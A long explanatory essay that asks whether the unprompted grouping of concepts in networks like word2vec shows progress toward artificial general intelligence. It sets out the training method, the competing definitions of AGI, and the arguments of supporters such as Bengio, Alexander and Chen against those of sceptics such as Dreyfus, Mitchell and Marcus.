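# Does deep learning's unprompted grouping of concepts show progress toward artificial general intelligence?

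## What the networks do, and the argument built on it

A neural network is a program built from adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers a little at a time until the program does its task well. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses networks with many layers. Networks trained only to predict text end up arranging words by meaning. Words for similar countries lie close together, and capital cities line up with their countries, although nobody labeled any word as a country or a capital.

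Some people take this unprompted grouping as a sign of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Others reply that it shows only a gain in one narrow task. The best-known and simplest example of such grouping is word2vec, a program that Google released in 2013.

### How word2vec learns

word2vec takes in plain text and produces a list of numbers, called a vector, for every word in its vocabulary. The list is typically a few hundred numbers long, and it stays the same in every sentence where the word appears. Researchers call it a word embedding. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two ways to train it. One, the continuous bag-of-words model, predicts a word from the four words before it and the four after it. The other, skip-gram, runs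 the opposite way and predicts the surrounding words from the word in the middle.

Take the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". Skip-gram starts from "Paris" and has to give a high probability to neighbours such as "capital" and "France". All the vectors begin as random numbers, so the early guesses are worthless. After each guess the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better, and it repeats this over millions or billions of words. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, wrote the goal as making this average as large as possible:

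$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\sum_{0<|k|\le m}\log P(x_{i+k}\mid x_i)$$

$N$ is the number of words in the training text, $x_i$ is the word at position $i$, $m$ is how many words on each side count as neighbours, and $k$ runs through those neighbouring positions. The probability comes from the vectors themselves:

$$P(b\mid a)=\frac{e^{\,u_b\cdot v_a}}{\sum_{z} e^{\,u_z\cdot v_a}}$$

Here $a$ is the given word, $v_a$ is its vector, and $b$ is a possible neighbour. Each word also has a second vector for its role as a neighbour, and $u_b$ is the one for $b$. The symbol $z$ stands for each word of the vocabulary in turn. The product in the exponent multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, so a well-matched pair gets a high probability of appearing together. Neither formula has a term for countries, cities or any other category.

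The denominator includes a term for every word in the vocabulary, which can mean millions of terms for each guess. The October paper therefore proposed negative sampling, which requires less computation because the network only has to tell a true neighbour from a few words drawn at random (two to five are enough when the text is large). Mikolov and colleagues also removed many occurrences of very common words, because the model learns more from seeing "France" near "Paris" than near "the".

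word2vec is not, strictly, deep. Its designers removed the hidden layer that earlier language networks had, accepting a cruder model that could get through far more text. The grouping does not depend on that simplification, though: they pointed out that vectors from recurrent networks, an older and more complex design, also got better at the same kind of task as the training text grew.

### The capital-city result

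Google's *Learning the meaning behind words* (2013), the post that announced the tool, illustrated the result by noting that Paris and France are related in the same way as Berlin and Germany, but not in the same way as Madrid and Italy. A chart showed similar countries next to each other and their capitals arranged in parallel. The October paper has a similar chart, which flattens vectors of 1,000 numbers into two dimensions. Much of the later argument relies on a remark in the chart's caption: "we did not provide any supervised information about what a capital city means".

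Because a chart can make results look better than they are, the researchers also used a scored test. To complete "Germany is to Berlin as France is to what?", they took the vector for "Berlin", subtracted "Germany", added "France", and found the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result, excluding the words in the question. This arithmetic works because of word statistics. Only exact matches counted, so synonyms were marked wrong. The January test set had 8,869 questions about meaning, covering capitals, currencies, American cities and their states, and family terms, and 10,675 about grammar. The best skip-gram model, trained on six billion words of Google News, answered 66.1% of the meaning questions correctly.

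That is well above chance for a vocabulary of a million words, but far from reliable. Mikolov and colleagues printed a sample of relationships from a smaller model and put its exact-match score at about 60%. The sample correctly lists Rome, Tokyo and Tallahassee as capitals, but it also lists tapas as the French counterpart of Japanese sushi and "plutonium" as the chemical symbol for uranium.

### What "without being told" covers

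The claim that nobody told the network about capitals is true in the limited sense that word2vec was trained without a list of capitals. In supervised training, people attach the right answer to each example, for instance by marking "Paris" as a capital city. In self-supervised training, which word2vec uses, the answers are already in the text, as the next word or a neighbouring word.

People supplied much else. They chose the goal of predicting neighbours, the number of neighbours, the length of the vectors and the rule for discarding common words. People also wrote the text, which was news. Journalists know that Paris is the capital of France and put the words together accordingly. *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (Tufino, 2025), a teaching paper for physics students, links the method to the linguist John R. Firth's line, "You shall know a word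 by the company it keeps." When Tufino asked a ready-trained model for the word that stands to "woman" as "surgeon" stands to "man", the answer was "nurse". Nobody labelled that association either; like the capitals, it came from the text.

The researchers also drew up the lists of countries and capitals by hand to test the vectors, and they chose which words to put on the chart. So "unprompted" means that the network was trained without labels. It does not mean that the structure arose without human knowledge in the training text, or that the network itself singled out capitals.

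The large language models (LLMs) behind today's chatbots also learn by predicting text, initially just the next word. But while word2vec gives "mole" the same vector whether the sentence is about an animal, a unit in chemistry or a mark on the skin, an LLM computes a new pattern of numbers for the word in each context. Both the fixed vectors and the new patterns are called representations.

### Generalisation

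Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "generalisation", which people use for at least three things.

The most modest is success on new cases of a familiar kind. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims for current AI, gives an example in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without. They then did the same task with pictures they had never seen.

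Success on new kinds of cases requires more than success on familiar kinds. The Monty Hall problem is a well-known puzzle about choosing between doors, and its standard answer appears widely online. According to the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, LLMs given an altered version tended to repeat the standard answer whether or not it still made sense, until developers patched those particular prompts. Newer tests, such as ARC-AGI-3, measure this ability directly. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar environments with no instructions, so it has to work out the goal. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a score of 62.7% on the test's standard set-up for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model of September 2026.

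Unprompted grouping, finally, is structure inside the network among concepts that were not part of the training goal, rather than success on any case. It can help with new cases of a familiar kind: if "Norway" and "Sweden" have similar vectors, a program that has learned to handle one will tend to handle the other in the same way. The chart of capitals does not show whether grouping also helps with cases of a new kind.

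### What counts as AGI

The oldest definition considered here comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter formalize this as an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one. With biased coins, an intelligent agent would notice after a few rounds and change its guess. They want to capture how quickly an agent adapts to situations it could not fully anticipate. They do not list the abilities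 this takes, and instead treat intelligence as the effect of those abilities, whatever they are. They define machine intelligence in general and set no threshold for AGI, so anyone who uses their measure for AGI has to add one.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do list the abilities. The group of thirty-three, which includes Marcus, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow a model of human intelligence from psychometrics, the science of mental testing, and divide the mind into ten broad abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each counts for 10% of the score, and 100% is AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, scored 57%. Knowing capitals would add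 little to a score, because geography is one of several subjects under social science, which counts for only 2% in total.

The third definition is the everyday one. METR's *AGI*, a short note from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes AGI as commonly meaning a hypothetical system at or above human level "across the vast majority of cognitive tasks". Because this definition has no formula or list of tests, it is easy to agree with but hard to apply. Anyone using it must first decide which tasks count, how many make a vast majority, and which humans set the level.

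These three definitions measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks and judged it under several families of definition. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. One researcher scored the sources, which date from 2024 and 2025, without an independent check, so the individual verdicts deserve some caution. The public argument shows the same pattern. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Their standard was "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", which Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* in order to reject their conclusion. Marcus and his co-authors say such standards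 weaken what the term used to mean. The AGI Society noted that when Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that AGI was here, neither gave a definition or a test.

For anyone who thinks AGI has already arrived, the question is whether word2vec's grouping of concepts was a step toward it.

### What "progress toward AGI" can mean

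"Progress toward" is as ambiguous as "AGI". A person who calls the grouping of concepts progress may mean that it is a component every general intelligence needs. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats progress this way. It lists six missing components, including continual learning and data efficiency, and claims that LLMs have made no progress on any of them. This reading requires a list of components, so it fits Hendrycks and colleagues' definition much better than Legg and Hutter's, which deliberately leaves the list open.

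The claim may instead be that AI is closer to AGI than it was before. Measuring this requires a scale, such as the percentage score of Hendrycks and colleagues, but how to combine the abilities into one score is disputed. With equal weights, a system that is perfect at nine abilities and has none of the tenth scores 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an extreme deficiency in one area usually impairs a person overall, and applies the same principle to machines. On a scale that follows this principle, improving an ability that is already strong may bring a system hardly any closer to AGI.

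The boldest reading holds that the training method that produced the grouping will reach AGI if people extend it far enough. The 2013 papers contain a smaller version of this expectation, that larger models would produce significantly better word vectors. With vectors of 600 numbers, accuracy on a subset of the analogy questions rose from 24.0% to 50.4% as the training text grew from 24 million to 783 million words. With vectors of 50 numbers, it rose only from 13.4% to 23.2%, so the researchers concluded that text and vectors had to grow together. Google's post named translation, question answering and conversational systems as uses, and did not mention general intelligence.

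One of these readings can easily be true while another is false. A component may be necessary for general intelligence but only a small part of what is needed, and a method may get much of the way there and then stop improving.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the argument from grouping to AGI runs like this:

1. Networks trained only to predict text form concepts unprompted.
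2. Researchers cannot fully explain how the networks do it.
3. Forming concepts unprompted is part of general intelligence.
4. Therefore the unprompted forming of concepts by networks is progress toward AGI.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough to support the conclusion if progress means gaining a component that general intelligence needs. Premise 2 matters only to someone who thinks the lack of an explanation is itself a sign of something, such as an ability deeper than the networks' designers built in.

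Sceptics dispute different parts of the argument. Those who think the vectors record how people use words, rather than how the world is, reject the word "concepts" in premise 1. Researchers who derive the arrangement of word vectors from counts of which words occur together dispute premise 2, at least for word2vec. Marcus and his co-authors mainly dispute the step to the conclusion. They argue that good performance on particular tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that very different processes can produce the same output, as happened with the pigeons.

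Supporters defend premises 1 and 3, and many could give up premise 2 without weakening their case much. They dispute their opponents' usually unstated premise that a gain seen in one narrow task has no bearing on other tasks.

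## The case that unprompted concept learning is progress

The arrangement in a chart of capitals matters only if it helps a network with something else, so people who see the grouping as progress start with what it does for the network. Their best-known account is *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021), a lecture by the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks.

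### How a lesson about Tuesday reaches Thursday

What a network learns about "Tuesday" carries over to "Thursday" when the two words have very similar vectors, and the same is true of "Norway" and "Sweden". Bengio and colleagues call this "automatic generalization" and consider it the main advantage of representing concepts as vectors.

A small example shows why it happens. Suppose a network has to judge whether "open" is a likely word in a sentence about a museum and a day of the week. In the simplest version, it multiplies the day's vector $v$ by a list of learned weights $w$, number by number, and adds the results to get a score. The scores for the two days differ by

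$$w\cdot v_{\text{Tue}}-w\cdot v_{\text{Thu}}=w\cdot\left(v_{\text{Tue}}-v_{\text{Thu}}\right)$$

When the vectors are nearly equal, this difference is close to zero unless the weights are very large.

Learning carries over in the same way. Let Tuesday's vector be (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), Thursday's (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), and that of an unrelated word, "granite", (−0.2, 0.8, 0.1). When the training text mentions a museum that opens on Tuesday, the training procedure adds, say, a tenth of Tuesday's vector to the weights. Tuesday's score rises by 0.098 and Thursday's by 0.102, while the score for "granite" falls by 0.006. The network has therefore learned about Thursday from text about Tuesday. Real networks have many layers and more complicated steps between them, but the effect persists as long as those steps do not greatly magnify small differences.

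The network generalises automatically, but not always correctly. If the museum closes on Thursdays, the network needs text that mentions this, and it has to use the one number that differs between the two days' vectors. It generalises the association between "woman" and "nurse" in the same way as the opening hours. Similar vectors are useful to the extent that the similarity suits the task, and similarity learned from ordinary text suits a great many tasks.

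These successes are all on new cases of a familiar kind, but Bengio and colleagues think the grouping matters beyond them. They think similar vectors make analogies easy, and that quick, intuitive analogy may be the main way people reason, with step-by-step logic developing much later. If they are right, the grouping supports something close to the centre of human thought, as the argument's third premise requires. However, they only suggest this, and the lecture contains no experiment that tests it.

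### Concepts that nobody had to write down

The mechanism also removed an obstacle that had held back an older style of AI, which Bengio and colleagues call the logic-inspired approach. Programmers designed its symbols by hand, along with the rules for reasoning about them. These symbols have no internal structure, so TUESDAY is no more like THURSDAY than like GRANITE until someone writes down that Tuesday and Thursday are weekdays. Someone must also write down that museums open on weekdays and that some museums are exceptions.

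There is too much everyday knowledge to write down this way. Chehreghani (2022), in *The Embeddings World and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives examples: water flows downward, a knife cuts cheese but cheese does not cut a knife, and a pigeon flies but an elephant does not. People learn millions of such facts and use them without effort. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onward, argued that human skill rests on this unspoken knowledge and that computers could never fully capture it.

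With learned vectors, people design only the rule for adjusting the network's connections, and the data determine what the vectors contain. The idea is much older than word2vec. Bengio and colleagues trace it to a 1986 demonstration on toy data by David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams, followed by work on real sentences by Bengio's group around 2000.

Self-supervised learning also removed the need for people to label examples, so networks can learn from plain text. The image-recognition breakthrough of 2012 depended on more than a million images that people had labelled. A label that picks one of $N$ categories conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a label from a list of a thousand kinds of object conveys at most about ten.

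Supporters see a resemblance to natural learning. Bengio and colleagues note that humans and animals seem to learn a vast amount about the world by observation, without any particular task in mind, and that this is why a person can learn to drive in a few hours of practice. A network that groups concepts while predicting text also acquires background knowledge before it is applied to a specific task, and its vectors then work well in later tasks. This usefulness is a stronger reason than the charts to call the grouping a component of general intelligence, because it concerns what the network can do with the structure.

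The three laureates do not claim that the component is enough. In their lecture, they describe "fundamental deficiencies of current deep learning that cannot be overcome by scaling alone". Networks need far more examples than people do, and they perform badly when conditions change. A person can imagine driving on the moon by recombining what they already know, and the laureates treat that ability as something designers still have to build into networks. They also list tasks that need a deliberate sequence of steps as a weakness, but that point has become dated since 2021 because developers now train models to work through long chains of written reasoning.

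### One training goal, many skills

When two words have similar vectors, what a model learns about one also applies to the other. A larger claim is that what a model learns by predicting text carries over to whole tasks. This claim gained supporters in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages.

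OpenAI's paper on the model, Radford (2019), describes existing systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Developers usually collected labelled examples for each new task. OpenAI's researchers hypothesised that ordinary text already contains demonstrations of many tasks. A web page may give a French phrase and then its English meaning, or a long post may end with "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") and a one-line summary. A network that predicts such text well has to learn something about translating and summarising, although nobody set it either task.

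The approach had modest success. According to OpenAI's announcement, which a blogger reproduced in *GPT-2* (2019), the model began to answer questions, understand passages, summarise and translate without task-specific training data. OpenAI said the model's scores were far below those of the best systems of the day. In summarising news articles, GPT-2 barely did better than a program that picked three sentences at random.

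Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, was more interested in GPT-2's range of skills than in its scores. His essay *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* (2019) opens with a message from a machine-learning researcher who thought GPT-2 was a pattern matcher that blended up text from the internet. Alexander agreed, but said the description fits people too. He asked readers to imagine a series of plagiarists. The first copies a sentence about mitochondria word for word, the second swaps a few words, and the third rebuilds the sentence. The last keeps only the underlying idea, and nobody calls that plagiarism. On this view, the difference between GPT-2 and a human writer is how finely each blends what it has taken in.

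Alexander had set out the reasoning behind this a day earlier in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* (2019). Much of the case depends on his claim that "modeling language necessarily involves modeling the world." A network may start by learning that texts about the American Civil War often use the word "Confederate". To keep improving its predictions, it has to learn more and more about how the war's people, places and causes are related. Alexander compares this with the brain, which also predicts what it will sense next. The need to predict is enough to produce a concept that nobody has supplied. Someone trying to make sense of a chirping noise, for example, may form the concept "bird" because it helps predict whether the chirping will go on and whether a winged animal is nearby.

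This argument adds a reason to the argument from unprompted grouping. If the pressure to predict produces concepts in both people and networks, the grouping looks like an early result of a process that could go much further.

Alexander acknowledged that GPT-2 had far to go. Asked to continue a battle scene from *The Lord of the Rings*, it added Aragorn, Gandalf and a fitting speech about glory, but it also included more than one Ring. Alexander likened the result to a dream. He also wrote that it would be an exaggeration to say that prediction is all the brain does. The blog post *GPT-2* summarised his thesis more boldly, as saying that all intelligence is predictive modelling and that AGI is a straight-line extension of GPT-2.

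Later events favour Alexander's milder version. Larger models trained on the same goal fixed most of the dreamlike faults, and Bengio and colleagues noted in 2021 that GPT-3, with 175 billion adjustable numbers, wrote noticeably better text than GPT-2. However, much of the ability of today's chatbots comes from further training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check, so it does not reflect next-word prediction alone.

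*Building AGI Using Language Models*, a post from the time of GPT-3, argues that a network has to learn about more than words to predict them well, because of how training scores errors. Bad spelling and grammar affect a very large share of predictions, so a network improves most by fixing them early. Mistakes of meaning and logic add much less to the total error. Once spelling and grammar are nearly perfect, though, these mistakes account for most of the remaining error, and the network can improve only by reducing them. The post concludes that the resulting world model could be the basis of a "proto-AGI", with other parts built around it.

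That explains why a network is under pressure to learn meaning, but not how much it can learn. Some facts about the world rarely affect which word comes next, and a network may run out of text or capacity before it learns them. The blog post *GPT-2* raises a different doubt. It argues that a system has to be a social actor with interests of its own to write text that does something in human affairs, and that nothing in the model's design was a forerunner of that.

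### A world made of embeddings

Chehreghani gives embeddings a more central role in AGI than any of these other writers does. He argues that pre-trained embeddings, vectors that a network learns once for general use, "provide a path toward AGI" alongside techniques such as reinforcement learning, which trains a program by reward. Most of the intelligence would go into making the vectors, and simple programs could then use them for many tasks.

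He calls the complete collection an embeddings world. It would have vectors for words, images, sounds and people in a social network, and eventually for the relationships between things. For a picture and a sheet of paper on a table, it would contain three vectors for the objects and three more, which he calls connectors, for the relative position of each pair.

Critics such as Dreyfus say that a program without a body handles descriptions that mean nothing to it. Chehreghani replies that a program could be situated in the embeddings world, where every object has a body of a sort, defined by its vector. Unconscious knowledge would be the vectors that the program uses most and can fetch fastest. People would compute new vectors as the real world changed, so he regards AGI as a process that matures over a long time, like a civilisation, and has no finishing date.

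Common sense is the most testable part of the proposal, and also where it looks weakest. Chehreghani suggests that a piece of common sense is, in its simplest form, a set of vectors that lie very close together. "Water" would be close to "downward" and far from "upward". But opposites appear in similar sentences, so embeddings learned from text often put them close together, and a vector close to "downward" will then be close to "upward" as well. The distance from "knife" to "cheese" also equals the distance from "cheese" to "knife", so it cannot record which one cuts the other. He does discuss asymmetry, but his solution is to limit which vectors each agent can reach, which does not record this either.

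The paper reports no experiments, and he says it is too early to discuss how anyone would build such a world. It mainly adds a clear statement of a hope to the case. A more modest claim is well supported, that a representation learned once, without labels, can save work on many later tasks. Bengio and colleagues say much the same when they call pre-training followed by adjustment for a particular task an important tool of deep learning.

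### Do different networks find the same arrangement?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, training goals and kinds of data are converging on similar representations because they are all modelling the same world. On this view, the grouping does not depend on one program or one collection of news articles. If it did, it would be weak evidence of anything general. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, text and photographs are the shadows, and a good enough network recovers the things that cast them.

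To test this, the researchers needed a way to compare vectors from networks that number things differently. They asked whether two networks agree about which items are neighbours. For each of $n$ items, they listed the $k$ items whose vectors were nearest according to one network, did the same with the other, and measured the overlap:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|A_i\cap B_i|}{k}$$

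Here $A_i$ and $B_i$ are the two lists of neighbours for item $i$, and the bars denote the number of items on both lists. A score of 1 means the networks have every neighbour in common.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models photographs from Wikipedia and the language models the captions for those photographs. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, although they had learned from text alone. The language models that matched more closely also tended to do better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

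The size of the effect is harder to interpret than its direction. The highest agreement between vision and language networks was about 0.16. With ten neighbours chosen from roughly a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01, so the networks clearly share something, but more than four in five neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether this mismatch is mostly noise or a sign of major differences. They also acknowledged that some information has no counterpart in another medium. For example, no photograph conveys exactly what a sentence about freedom of speech does.

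Later tests have strengthened and narrowed the hypothesis. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one text model into those of another without using any matched pairs. In the best cases, the cosine similarity between the translated vector and the true one reached 0.92, where 1 means the same direction. This would be impossible if the two models' arrangements of vectors had nothing in common. However, text models are trained on much the same internet text, so their agreement could come from that overlap as easily as from the world the text describes.

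In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even when they have nothing more in common. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the items to measure the scores expected by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. The representations still showed agreement on which items are neighbours, including between vision and language, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

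The finding that survives is close to what the charts of 2013 showed, that similar things end up near each other. The Tuesday and Thursday argument depends on this finding, but the finding gives much less support to the idea that all networks are approaching a single, complete model of reality. Even the comparison of photographs with captions has a weakness as evidence for that idea. People wrote the captions to describe the photographs, so some of the structure that the two kinds of network share may be what people notice and choose to mention.

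### The claim that AGI has arrived

Everyone cited so far claims at most that the grouping, or the training that produces it, leads toward AGI. In *Nature* in February 2026, Chen and colleagues, four researchers from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, claim that AGI has already been achieved. Their argument hardly depends on how a network arranges its concepts.

Chen and colleagues start from how people judge one another. People cannot observe general intelligence in others directly, so they infer it from what others say and do, because it best explains competence across many subjects. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to LLMs, which hold conversations, write working programs and solve hard mathematical problems. They argue that general intelligence is also the best explanation for this range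 of abilities.

They also reject tests that people would fail. A generally intelligent person makes mistakes, knows nothing about many subjects and is rarely the best in the world at anything. In their view, demanding perfection or universal expertise from a machine would be unfair, and a machine doesn't have to think the way a human does.

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that LLMs have no world model by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. An LLM can predict that a glass dropped on a tiled floor will probably break and that a pillow will not. This example is easy, since plenty of text describes broken glasses. The reply is stronger for unfamiliar situations, where a model cannot rely on descriptions in its training data.

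Another objection is that a child learns a new word from a few examples, while an LLM needs more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chen and colleagues reply that what a system can do now is a separate matter from how efficiently it learned. Evolution also gives humans a head start, and a trained LLM can often pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt. This reply works well if AGI is defined by present abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it. But Legg and Hutter wanted their definition to capture how quickly an agent adapts, so for them slow learning would count against a machine if it persisted in new environments.

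LLMs usually wait for someone to give them a goal, and some critics think that a real intelligence would have its own. Chen and colleagues compare such a system to an imagined oracle at Delphi that always answers correctly, but only when asked. Its lack of initiative would not make it unintelligent. That also answers the blogger who thought a machine needed interests of its own, but only if the question is about intelligence. A system that cannot pursue an aim for months may still be unable to do many human jobs, which matters to people who define AGI by the tasks it can do.

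An inference to the best explanation is convincing only if the alternative explanations are worse. Marcus and his co-authors dispute the conclusion in a published reply, and philosophers have long worried that a big enough table of stored answers could produce intelligent behaviour without intelligence. Chen and colleagues think such alternatives are implausible because LLMs can do so many different things, including solve new problems.

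The claim that AI has reached AGI needs different evidence from the claim that the grouping of concepts was a step toward it. Chen and colleagues could be wrong that AI has reached AGI, perhaps because today's models still lack some ability that general intelligence requires, and the vectors for Tuesday and Thursday would still be a useful component. Even if they are right, that doesn't show that the grouping mattered much. LLMs also differ from word2vec in their design, size and the training that follows text prediction, and we can't tell from the finished system's good behaviour how much each of these contributed.

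## The case that narrow gains do not show general intelligence

Many sceptics accept that networks group concepts unprompted and that the grouping is useful, but dispute that this shows progress toward general intelligence. Some argue that a gain in a narrow task need not be progress toward AGI. Others argue that a network can give the right output without the understanding a person would need to give it. The physicist David Deutsch goes further. He thinks that general intelligence consists in creating explanations, and that no program gets explanations by extrapolating from data.

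### The monkey and the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that computers would be unable to reproduce unspoken human knowledge, also objected to the way AI researchers measured their progress. He accused them of the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that AI research has been moving along a continuum towards true AI since it began, so that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree "was making progress towards landing on the moon".

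Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the idea to deep learning in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She collected cases of people calling a narrow success a first step. People said this of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM said it of its Watson system, and the most recent case was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

A monkey that climbs a tree gets a few metres closer to the moon. Its height is easy to measure and increases with every branch, but no amount of climbing produces a rocket. A sceptic can make the same argument about word2vec's scores. Accuracy on questions about capitals rose as the training text grew, but the rise may have had nothing to do with whatever general intelligence requires.

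Mitchell's evidence that AI research is in the monkey's position comes mostly from history. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected an early neural network, the perceptron, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The expert systems of the 1980s followed rules written by human specialists, but they failed in unfamiliar situations because the rules left out the common sense that the specialists also relied on. Each time, optimism attracted funding, and funders withdrew it when progress stalled.

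This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts, but a weaker reason to think that a particular method is a dead end, as one of Mitchell's own examples shows. The neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s worked on simple problems but could not handle complex ones, so in 1990 they looked like a dead end. With far more data, faster chips and better training methods, networks of the same general kind later produced the advances in speech recognition and translation that she describes. Anyone who dismissed the method in 1990 would have been wrong about those advances, though not necessarily about AGI.

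The argument therefore needs a second premise, that general intelligence requires something more narrow successes will not supply. Dreyfus and Mitchell both identify this as common sense. For Mitchell, it includes an infant's basic grasp of space, time, cause and other people, as well as factual knowledge. It also includes the ability to form general ideas from particular cases and to draw analogies with past experience. In 2021 she wrote that no one knew how to give machines these abilities.

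Part of her case is out of date. She listed conversation among the things that people do without much thought but that are hardest for machines, and within a few years chatbots were conversing with hundreds of millions of users. She also rightly noted that "common sense" had become an umbrella term for whatever AI systems lack. That makes the term hard to use as evidence, because if it covers whatever machines cannot yet do, then by definition no machine can ever acquire it.

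Even with the second premise, the fallacy does not undermine every claim of progress. It most damages the belief that the training method behind the grouping will reach AGI if people extend it far enough. The claim that similar vectors are a useful component is safer. Nobody could have built a rocket without metalworking, even though medieval smiths were not on their way to the moon.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

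Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to Mitchell's paper in a comment on a forum post about it (Eevee, 2021). He agreed with her that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, "given the importance of few-shot learning".

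Few-shot learning means picking up a task from a few examples. Suppose a shop wants to sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. With older methods, its programmers would have collected thousands of labelled reviews and used them to train a network that could do nothing else. With GPT-3, they could put three or four labelled reviews into the prompt, followed by an unlabelled one, and the model would usually supply the missing label. This doesn't change any of the model's internal numbers. If the next prompt contains pairs of English and French words, the same network will translate.

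Deep Blue lacked this ability to pick up tasks quickly, and could not have learned to play draughts from any number of examples. The ability is also relevant to Mitchell's complaint that networks cannot apply what they have learned to new situations, and it is close to the centre of what Legg and Hutter meant by intelligence.

A model that classifies reviews after seeing a few labelled examples in its prompt may be using a skill it already learned in training, since the web is full of reviews with ratings attached. The examples may only indicate which familiar task the user wants. Learning a task that never occurred in the training text would be stronger evidence of general intelligence. An experimenter can distinguish the two by inventing a rule, or by swapping the labels so that "favourable" marks the complaints, and checking whether the model's answers follow the examples or the patterns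 it learned in training.

A longer response, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but objects to placing GPT-3 near the chess computers. Its reasoning relies on some guessed numbers. If chess is 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 is 1%, then GPT-3 is closer to the full 100% when distance means the number of times one has to multiply by ten:

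$$\log_{10}\frac{1}{0.001}=3,\qquad \log_{10}\frac{100}{1}=2$$

GPT-3 would be three such multiplications beyond chess and two short of general intelligence. The arithmetic is correct, but giving chess and GPT-3 a percentage of general intelligence assumes that they lie on one scale, which is what Dreyfus denied. A better argument in the review is that researchers could apply the search techniques from chess programs to many other problems that involve searching a tree of options, so the gain was narrow, but less narrow than it seemed.

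### What a gap would look like

Later in 2021 Ngo defended the continuum directly in an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, published as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Ngo holds that there is "a continuous spectrum between pattern-memorisation and general intelligence". Like Scott Alexander, he expects that a system that has to store more and more patterns from the real world will build a model of that world, because it has to represent the patterns abstractly and infer some parts from others. Ngo admitted that he came to this view only after seeing OpenAI's language models, so their success supports it less than it would have if he had predicted it in advance.

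Yudkowsky replied that one can accept all this without expecting networks like GPT-3 to cover the whole spectrum. Earlier designs learned shallow patterns but struggled with deeper ones, and the same could happen to the current design before it learns to generalise from as few examples as people need. This is a more careful version of the monkey analogy, in which there may be a continuous path from the tree to the moon but the monkey may still be unable to follow it.

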